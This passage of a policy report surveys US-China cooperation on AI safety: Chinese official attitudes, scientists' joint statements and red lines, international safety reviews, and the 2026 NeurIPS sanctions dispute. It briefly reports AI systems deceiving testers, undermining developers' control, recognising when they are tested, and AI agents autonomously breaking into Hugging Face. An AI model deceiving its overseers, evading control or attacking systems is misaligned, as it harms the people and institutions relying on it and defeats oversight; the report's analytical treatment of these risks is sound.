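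In late 2025, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank reached a similar conclusion. It found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

The models in these tests predate the Chinese releases of 2026, and safeguards may have improved since. Concordia AI, which published its latest *State of AI Safety in China* report in July 2026, also runs a platform that tracks frontier model risks. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Risk can rise even as safeguards improve, because a more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail.

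Weak refusals can occasionally help defenders. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by agents built on OpenAI models, guardrails kept American frontier models from helping, so the company used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 called for a global slowdown, but also for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Two days later a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about calls by Amodei, Elon Musk and others to slow down. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance" (Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026)). The state newspaper Global Times reported in *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* that he urged all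 parties to promote AI development that is open and benefits everyone.

Guo rejected the way Amodei had made the case and offered no slowdown. In his reported remarks, he did not address whether AI is moving too fast. The next day he said that AI's "incredible speed" made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). Beijing's position is thus to keep developing AI quickly while adding safeguards, with the United Nations as the main governing body.

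Amodei's proposal gave China little reason to agree. China would have had to slow down while still behind, under chip restrictions meant to keep it behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. A proposal without the chip restrictions would have been a better test of whether Beijing objects to the slowdown itself.

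### Is the concern real?

Arguments that China's concern about AI safety is real often rely on quotations. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a good collection, including Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in 2025 that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI is an American group that wants international limits on advanced AI, and it selected statements that support cooperation. Many of them come from speeches to foreign audiences, where warnings are easy to make and make China look responsible.

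Statements to domestic audiences are better evidence. Xi warned about the risks of future technologies at a Politburo study session in January 2026, and he gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference in July. TC260 wrote its framework mainly for Chinese developers and regulators, and its examples of models deceiving testers would be an odd choice if it were meant only to impress foreigners. Z.ai's delay is also good evidence, since holding back the weights probably lost the company some users.

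Sceptics can reply that safety concerns have rarely prevailed when they conflicted with growth. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models gave loss of control from human-level AI only a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Lu notes that Beijing treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while its own models lagged, and became more vocal as they approached the frontier. She leaves open whether this is because stronger models are more dangerous or because a leading AI power needs something to say about safety.

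The sceptics are right that safety is not China's first priority, since TC260 itself puts development first. But China's record suggests a government that worries about AI's dangers and is unwilling to sacrifice much to reduce them, rather than one that is indifferent or alarmed. Even such modest concern could sustain a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though probably not limits on development.

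Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. She also expects Beijing to keep supporting open-source AI, which makes other countries dependent on Chinese technology. A binding rule that kept a leading Chinese model off the market until it passed a test for dangerous abilities would be much stronger evidence of concern than another speech.

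## What have scientists agreed on across borders?

Senior scientists from China and the West have agreed in writing that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, that it should never do certain things, and that some safety research deserves priority. These agreements don't bind any government, and it is hard to trace any law or policy to them. Some are short statements calling on governments and companies to act. Others are long assessments of the evidence that leave the decisions to governments.

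### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum runs the series and takes no money from companies' AI laboratories. It started inside the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

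| Meeting | Partners of the Safe AI Forum | Some who signed or took part | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None (the four conveners called the meeting) | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang, Max Tegmark | Joint action on research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Geoffrey Hinton; the head of Zhipu; ByteDance's head of research | Five red lines |
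| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Former Irish president Mary Robinson; Fu Ying; an Anthropic researcher | Emergency plans, proof of safety, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Hinton, Yao, Russell, Fu Ying | Protection against AI that deceives its developers |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Protection against AI-enabled attacks |

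The organisers tend to invite people who already take extreme risks seriously, so a unanimous statement is weak evidence of what most Chinese or Western AI researchers think. It does show that prominent Chinese figures, including a former vice minister and the head of a leading AI company, were willing to sign strong warnings.

### The Beijing red lines

In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed five limits:

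- Replication and improvement: an AI system should not be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless people explicitly approve and help. The ban extends to building new systems at least as capable as itself.
- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
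- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

Most of these limits apply to what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. That makes them strict, but it also lets testers look for violations before anyone gets hurt. Terms such as "unduly", "substantially" and "human approval" are vague. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that companies may have strong reasons to automate their own research once agents are good enough. If a manager approves a month of automated research without following the details, it is unclear whether the AI has violated the limit.

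The signatories wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and to admit a country's AI to world markets only if that country's rules met a global standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Developers and government funders would also spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

AI may already have crossed the red line on cyberattacks. No human attacker directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though it is debatable whether the damage was serious enough to count. No government had agreed on who would decide that or what should happen next, so the red line is closer to a warning than to a rule.

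### From red lines to proof of safety

The Venice meeting proposed some of the missing procedures. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that regulators set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be getting close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims, and governments could require experts to approve the safety case before training continued. Monitoring would continue after release.

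The signatories also admitted that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist, and that testing gives only a rough picture of a model. If so, no developer could currently write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model, and a strict regulator would have to halt the work. Some supporters would welcome that result, but a government that wants its companies to stay ahead would see it as, in effect, a moratorium.

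The Venice meeting also produced two proposals that would require less of states. The first is for national authorities to report incidents to each other and prepare a joint emergency plan. The second is for governments and philanthropists to fund research on how states could check one another's claims without exposing secrets.

In their July 2025 Shanghai statement, the scientists claimed that some AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* describes the meeting's subject as "AI misalignment risk", the risk that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. The signatories asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and for systems built to be safe from the start. The meeting ended the day before China's main AI conference opened in the same city, and the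 participants presented their statement to senior Chinese officials.

### Why London turned to cyberattacks and biology

In London, the scientists discussed people who would use AI to attack others. The signatories argued that AI helps malicious groups by letting less capable people cause harm and by increasing the harm that anyone can cause. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, published the full statement in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

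They put cyberattacks first because frontier AI systems already had the relevant abilities. The systems could do in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Their abilities in biology were advancing more slowly, but within two years they had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. By mid-2025 these systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work.

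The choice of subject probably had a political advantage too. Terrorists and criminals threaten both the United States and China, so neither government has to admit fault to agree. The statement covers "non-state actors" and does not mention cyberattacks by governments, which the two countries regularly accuse each other of carrying out.

The signatories forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, by April 2027, and expected significant damage in the same period. The forecast has a clear date but is otherwise vague, since "certain" capabilities could range from one advanced technique to the ability to shut down an electrical grid. The July break-in at Hugging Face does not establish whether the forecast was right, because it showed what agents could do, not what unskilled criminals could obtain.

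The forecast is still plausible. Barry estimated that open-weight models lag closed models by six to seven months in hacking. At that rate, the abilities closed models had in April 2026 would reach open-weight models around October or November, well within the year. Someone would still have to remove the safeguards and choose a target, and defenders would have the same models.

The London group wanted governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger tests and delayed release, backed by a "legal compact" and not just voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get early access to the strongest models so they could repair weaknesses, and other users of the most dangerous models might have to prove their identity. To guard against biological attacks, the group recommended mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. It also recommended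 removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, one of the few precautions that might still work after the weights are published.

This was a large change from Beijing two years earlier, where the signatories wanted no AI system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. In London they assumed that very capable attack systems would exist and tried to control who could use them.

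The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in the official Chinese translation they should commit to jointly preventing the threats. The English text gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These are probably translation slips, and they don't change what the scientists asked for, though they would matter much more in a treaty.

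### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus of April 2025 is about research, so it asks less of governments. Singapore's government brought together about a hundred people for a day while ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was in the city. Many of them had come for ICLR anyway. A committee that included Bengio, Russell, Zhang and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan prepared a draft, which the participants then helped to revise. They sorted safety research into three areas:

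- Risk assessment covers ways to find out how likely and how serious a harm is, for example by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack.
- Development covers ways to build systems that do what people want, for example by training a model to be honest.
- Control covers ways to watch a system in use and step in when it misbehaves, for example with a monitor that can shut down an agent.

The areas are meant to work as successive defences. If tests miss a dangerous tendency, better training may have weakened it. If training also fails, monitoring may still detect it.

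Participants came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences in China, and from Western organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute. Singapore held a second exchange in May 2026, and Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes account of the spread of AI agents and the growth of misuse. It lists people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei, which has been on an American export blacklist since 2019. Few other documents on AI have involved both Huawei and American laboratories.

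Agreement was easier partly because the list is so broad. It covers most of what safety researchers already do, so few of them had to give anything up. But a funding agency with money for three projects would still have to set its own priorities.

### Two reviews of the evidence

The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel's report both review existing research. They differ mainly in who supports them and how much they cover.

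| | International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | UN panel's preliminary report (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Bengio as chair | Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Who chooses the experts | Over 30 countries and international bodies nominate advisers; the chair leads a separate team of writers | The UN General Assembly appoints 40 members for three years |
| Subject | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | All non-military AI, including jobs, education, languages and human rights |
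| Publisher | Britain's AI Security Institute | United Nations |

More than 100 experts guided the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. China was among the countries that backed it. Bengio confirmed at the time that the United States, which had backed the previous edition, declined to back this one. Americans still contributed.

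China and the United States also disagree over the UN panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Because members serve as individuals, the panel still includes two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both university computer scientists. The Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business.

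Both groups found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes safety tests before release less reliable. The Safety Report sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. It also found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. The United Nations panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act now with too little evidence or wait and risk getting it too late. The panel counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that few measure whether they work.

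The 2026 texts differ in how strongly they warn about biological weapons. The Safety Report noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. The UN panel, appointed by the General Assembly, was the most cautious. It agreed that AI is lowering the expertise required, but called the actual extent of the risk "poorly understood". The London scientists, a group that chose its own members, gave the strongest warning, that AI might soon let far more people attempt attacks with mass casualties. The panel is a better guide to what is widely accepted, though a broad panel may be slow to recognise a new danger.

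Agreement between these texts is also not independent confirmation, because Bengio chairs or co-chairs both reviews, co-founded IDAIS and helped plan the Singapore meeting.

Neither review recommends policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts policy recommendations outside its scope, and the UN panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Governments that disagree about regulation can still accept the same account of what AI can do, while recommendations would give them something to dispute. Avoiding recommendations is hard, though. The UN panel wrote that new national AI safety institutes may help countries build capacity, and that a platform based at the United Nations is "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists.

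### Is the UN panel independent?

Governments appointed the panel's members, a UN office coordinates its secretariat, and some members have worked for companies with a stake in AI. These ties leave room to doubt Secretary-General António Guterres's description of the panel as "fully independent" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The panel's favorable comments about a UN platform raise the same concern, since the United Nations would gain from such a platform.

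The report's wording is also oddly diplomatic in places. In its account of AI in elections, the panel mentions fake calls in the voice of "a sitting Head of State" without naming President Biden. It names Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote.

The panel's defenders can point to its rules, funding and findings as evidence of its independence. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. The acknowledged donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and include neither the United States nor China. The findings are also inconvenient for both countries, because the panel found fault with the safeguards of both closed models, which leading American companies favour, and open-weight models, which leading Chinese companies favour.

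On balance the rules are reasonable, but the panel has had little time to show how it behaves under pressure. Its members wrote the preliminary report within about three months of their first meeting. The first comprehensive report, planned for 2027 (United Nations, 2026), will be a better test, especially if a powerful member state objects to a finding. The Safety Report raises similar doubts, because the British government commissioned it and a British government institute publishes it.

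### Have governments acted on these texts?

No one can show that an IDAIS statement caused any of its proposals to be included in an official text, though several cases come close.

The Venice signatories and China's government have both used the phrase "public good," but about different things, so it isn't a clear point of agreement. The signatories called AI safety a global public good in September 2024. Ten months later, China's government called AI itself "an international public good that benefits humanity" in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025). Calling safety a public good suggests paying for precautions, while calling AI one suggests spreading it more widely. Chinese diplomats had also used the phrase for years about other projects.

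The red lines have a better claim to have influenced policy. The Beijing scientists presented theirs to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account. Two months later, Concordia AI urged the Seoul summit to agree on red lines and cited the Beijing meeting as a source of ideas. At the same summit, sixteen companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. One was Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. However, Britain had been pressing companies for similar policies since 2023, so they might well have made the promise without the scientists.

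The closest match in content is Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 framework, a voluntary document that sets yellow and red lines. Two of the laboratory's researchers, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, had signed the Venice statement, which also paired red lines with early-warning thresholds. The laboratory could still have taken the idea from elsewhere, because the Venice signatories said they were building on companies' existing policies.

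In August 2026, four months after London, Zhipu again did something the scientists had asked for when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3. The American-Chinese incident channel of September 2026 likewise resembles proposals from Venice and London. But the events of that summer offer a simpler explanation for both. Zhipu's model could hack, and the two governments had just watched AI agents break into a well-known platform, so the company and the governments could see the problem without a scientists' statement.

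The UN panel's origin is the clearest case of expert advice reaching an official text. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI proposed an international scientific panel in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. That September, member states promised to create one in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly did so in 2025. One of the advisers was Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the first three IDAIS statements. States were already negotiating the compact while the advisers were writing, so each text could have influenced the other.

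The institution these advisers advised had asked for their views and was already preparing to act, an advantage the IDAIS scientists lack. IDAIS can probably best influence policy through participants who also advise their governments, such as Xue Lan in China. That influence would be very hard to trace, because advisers seldom reveal where a minister got an idea.

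## Do research conferences still connect Chinese and Western researchers?

Chinese and Western AI researchers still attend the same conferences, but few of them write papers together. Only about 3% of the papers at the field's leading conference have authors from both American and Chinese institutions. In March 2026, a mistaken sanctions rule nearly excluded several large Chinese companies from that conference, and the dispute continued after the rule ended.

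### Why conferences matter

Machine learning researchers publish their main results at conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences publish theirs in journals and use conferences to discuss them. Authors submit full papers, other researchers review them, and the conference publishes the ones it accepts. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the three most important, along with ICML and ICLR. In 2025 it received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Google Scholar ranks it first in AI and seventh among all publications by citations (University of Central Florida, 2025).

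An accepted paper can determine whether someone gets a job. Chinese universities use a catalogue of conferences kept by the China Computer Federation (CCF) when they assess and promote staff, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. Companies also recruit at conferences. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025, and ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou had booths there, partly to persuade Chinese graduates of American universities to return to China, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. Much of the useful contact happens in smaller workshops or in meetings held alongside the main programme, such as the Singapore Consensus meeting.

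### How many papers do they write together?

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025 had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. A summary of the article, Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, gives 134 out of 4,497 for 2024. The number of joint papers rose slightly, but their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

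Three per cent of all papers amounts to a larger share of American papers, because most papers have no American author. At ICLR 2026, American institutions accounted for 31.9% of papers and mainland Chinese ones for 43.7%, according to an analysis by Dmytro Lopushanskyy reported by the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網. If the American share was similar at NeurIPS, about one American paper in twelve had a co-author at a Chinese institution, which is still few for the two countries that produce most of the research.

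WIRED used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to analyze the papers, so some errors are likely. The method also has limits that better software wouldn't fix. It classifies papers by their authors' institutions, so a paper by a Chinese professor at Stanford and her American student counts as American. A paper might also count as joint because one author has posts in both countries, even if nobody collaborated across the Pacific. And researchers can build on each other's work without meeting. For example, WIRED found that 106 Chinese papers featured Meta's Llama.

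According to The Wire China, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a database of scholarly literature, and found that American-Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. She sees two clusters forming, one centred on each country. WIRED's figures are consistent with this, since they cover only two years, both after the peak.

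Political tension probably explains only part of the decline in the share of joint papers. Chinese researchers now publish far more than they did, often with each other, which lowers that share even if nobody ends a collaboration. The Association for Computing Machinery told The Wire China that 40% of its 40,000 articles in 2025 had corresponding authors in China, double the 2020 figure. But researchers also describe a real loss of contact. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was NeurIPS's communications chair in 2025, said he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries.

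Nobody appears to have published a count of joint papers on AI safety alone. If one in twenty joint NeurIPS papers were about safety, which is only an illustrative guess, there would be about seven a year. The real number could be lower. According to 鉅亨網, Chinese researchers concentrate on technical results and spend less time than their Silicon Valley colleagues on debates such as AI safety, though this is only an impression.

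### Who writes the papers now?

Western researchers can no longer follow the field while ignoring Chinese institutions. Tsinghua University appeared on 390 NeurIPS papers in 2025, more than any other university or company, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. Google came second, followed by Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences.

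The Wire China, citing the analysts at AI World, reported that Tsinghua had "replaced" Google in first place, but some of Google's fall may be due to a change of method. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) explains that AI World covered every accepted paper in 2025, whereas the previous year's assessment mainly covered papers that reviewers had picked out for talks and special mention. American institutions do better in that smaller group. At ICLR 2026, they had about 40% of the papers chosen for talks, compared with 30% for Chinese institutions.

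Many of the "American" papers also have Chinese authors. Graduates of Chinese universities made up 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022, according to a Paulson Institute study that KrASIA cites. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that of 100 Chinese researchers at American organisations who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere.

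These researchers may have classmates and former supervisors in Chinese laboratories, and counts of joint papers do not measure those ties. Those who return to China can keep their American contacts. One who returned is Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. However, the 100 had all arrived at American organisations by 2019, so their careers are little evidence of whether younger researchers still come. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that he now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

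### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

On 23 March, NeurIPS said in its handbook for authors that American law barred the California-based foundation that runs the conference from reviewing or publishing work from sanctioned institutions. For the list of these institutions, the handbook linked to a search tool of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which covers many more organisations than the conference had to exclude, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Read literally, the rule shut out Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC, as Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* explained. It would also have shut out their co-authors.

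On Wednesday the China Computer Federation (CCF) called on Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and stop submitting papers. It threatened to remove the conference from its catalogue unless NeurIPS changed its rule barring submissions based on a US sanctions list (HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊*). The threat was serious for Chinese academics because a paper at a conference outside the catalogue may count for little when they seek promotion.

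The protest spread on Thursday. The Chinese Association of Automation announced that it would remove NeurIPS from its own list. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, also protested by refusing to review papers, although the rule did not affect her or her university.

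On Friday 27 March, CAST stopped taking applications for money to attend NeurIPS and announced that its own programmes would not count papers from the 2026 conference among a researcher's achievements. Later that day NeurIPS withdrew the rule and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and denied ever intending to go beyond what the law required. The explanation is plausible, since the corrected rule matches the conference's earlier practice as the Reuters reporter Eduardo Baptista described it.

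CAST kept its measures after the apology, but its second statement was milder than a full boycott. 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* reported that scholars could still submit papers, and could attend with their own or other people's money. CAST promised not to treat either choice as a political or moral issue. Authors could also apply to have a 2026 paper recognised if the national society for their subject vouched for it. CAST left the rules for 2027 open.

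### What is the difference between the lists?

OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) is the strictest. Americans may not do business with anyone on it, and its targets are often militants and drug traffickers. NeurIPS's corrected rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, treats reviewing, editing and publishing as services that the foundation may not provide to an SDN or anyone affiliated with one.

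The other lists forbid particular kinds of dealing. One, also kept by OFAC, bars Americans from buying shares in Chinese companies with alleged military ties. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. Huawei is on both, but neither stops an American conference from reviewing Huawei's papers. The March link mattered because OFAC's search tool returns companies from its narrower lists along with the SDNs.

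An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's article also confused the lists, placing Huawei, SenseTime and three other technology companies on the SDN list. If they were on it, the correction would not have helped them.

The corrected rule still excludes Chinese organisations on the SDN list, which has 873 Chinese entities according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*. NeurIPS may also have changed when it checks for sanctions. Caixin found that it had previously dealt with them case by case after accepting a paper, and had never made compliance a condition of submission (聯合新聞網's *AI頂級會議拒受制裁機構論文*).

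The law may not require even this much. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, and journals went on reviewing work from Iran and Cuba. That decision was about whole countries, so it may not protect a conference that reviews a paper from a listed organisation. Yasser Roudi of King's College London suggested that NeurIPS should at least reveal whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

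### Did Chinese researchers stay away from Sydney?

Many Chinese researchers hesitated to submit papers to NeurIPS in the spring. One who had helped run the review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his peers would not submit because they feared officials would consider it "politically incorrect". The 2026 conference was due to open in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller sites in Paris and Atlanta. By early December, NeurIPS had not published totals for submissions, accepted papers or attendance, so the size of any boycott is unknown.

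The available evidence suggests that any drop in Chinese participation has been limited. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, well above the previous year's number, and accepted 102, including 48 for Sydney. But these figures are not broken down by country, and workshop organisers are a small and committed group. The organising committee still included people from Peking University and Ant Group.

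NeurIPS also invited Liu Tieyan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, to speak on the main stage on 8 December. He was the first person employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute to be invited to give a solo talk there, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). His acceptance shows that a prominent Chinese scientist felt free to appear, though an institute head has less reason than a young lecturer to worry about a promotion committee.

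IJCAI, a long-established AI conference, offers a rough comparison. The CCF had downgraded it from A to B in its catalogue, but Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers to the August 2026 meeting, over 60% of the total. 雷峰网 concluded that people may overrate the catalogue's influence. However, a downgrade is a much weaker signal than a call to boycott. Strong Chinese showings at ICLR and ICML in 2026 are not evidence about the dispute's effect, because authors had submitted those papers before it began.

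The more lasting effect may be on which conferences Chinese institutions fund. CAST promised to redirect its NeurIPS funds to domestic conferences and to foreign ones it considers fair. CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

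Building a rival to NeurIPS would take a long time because a conference's prestige depends on the authors and reviewers it already attracts, but China has enough strong researchers to fill one. If a Chinese rival succeeded and few foreigners attended, Western scientists would lose an easy way to learn what Chinese laboratories are doing, including their work on safety.

### Visas, investigations and exit bans

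Moving a conference out of the United States doesn't guarantee that Chinese researchers with accepted papers can attend to present them. When IJCAI met in Bremen, China had the most registrations of any country, 669, just ahead of Germany, but far fewer Chinese researchers attended than registered. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the shortfall to strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou.

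The Trump administration has tightened visas for foreign students and begun revoking those of Chinese students with ties to the Chinese government. At NeurIPS in 2025, Chinese doctoral students studying in the United States told Nikkei they were unsure whether they could stay in the country, and one at Princeton was considering a job at ByteDance.

American scientists also remember the China Initiative, which the first Trump administration launched against economic espionage. It ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. The programme is over, but Ren said people still worry about whether to even give a talk at a Chinese university. The professor at the public university is cautious in his contacts with Chinese colleagues, although all of his research is public. Such caution could especially damage safety research, where an innocent question about how to get around a model's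 safeguards might look suspicious to an investigator.

China restricts travel as well. In March 2026 Reuters noted reports that the authorities had barred two executives of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed its $2 billion sale to Meta. The case gives people with commercially valuable knowledge reason to wonder whether they will need official approval for their next trip abroad, but it was a dispute over a takeover and doesn't show that China stops ordinary researchers from going to conferences.

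## What have the US and Chinese governments agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side included this in its written statements after the meeting. None of these agreements limits what companies in either country may build.

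### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about China's misuse of it. The Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, and it objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The choice of delegates reflected these different priorities, since Chhabra and Center worked on technology and security while Yang's job was relations with the United States. The governments published separate accounts of the talks and did not hold a second round before President Biden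 left office.

Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This probably required little concession from either side, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The statement also doesn't cover AI systems that might detect an incoming attack or advise a president how to respond. But both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, whereas the military understanding of 2026 is not in writing on both sides.

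### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

A few days after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and found that the US emphasized deals and China a doctrine.

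The doctrine was a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In May the White House based this relationship on "fairness and reciprocity" (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). By September it had added "respect", making the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese diplomats routinely ask for "mutual respect", so the addition moved Washington's wording a little closer to Beijing's.

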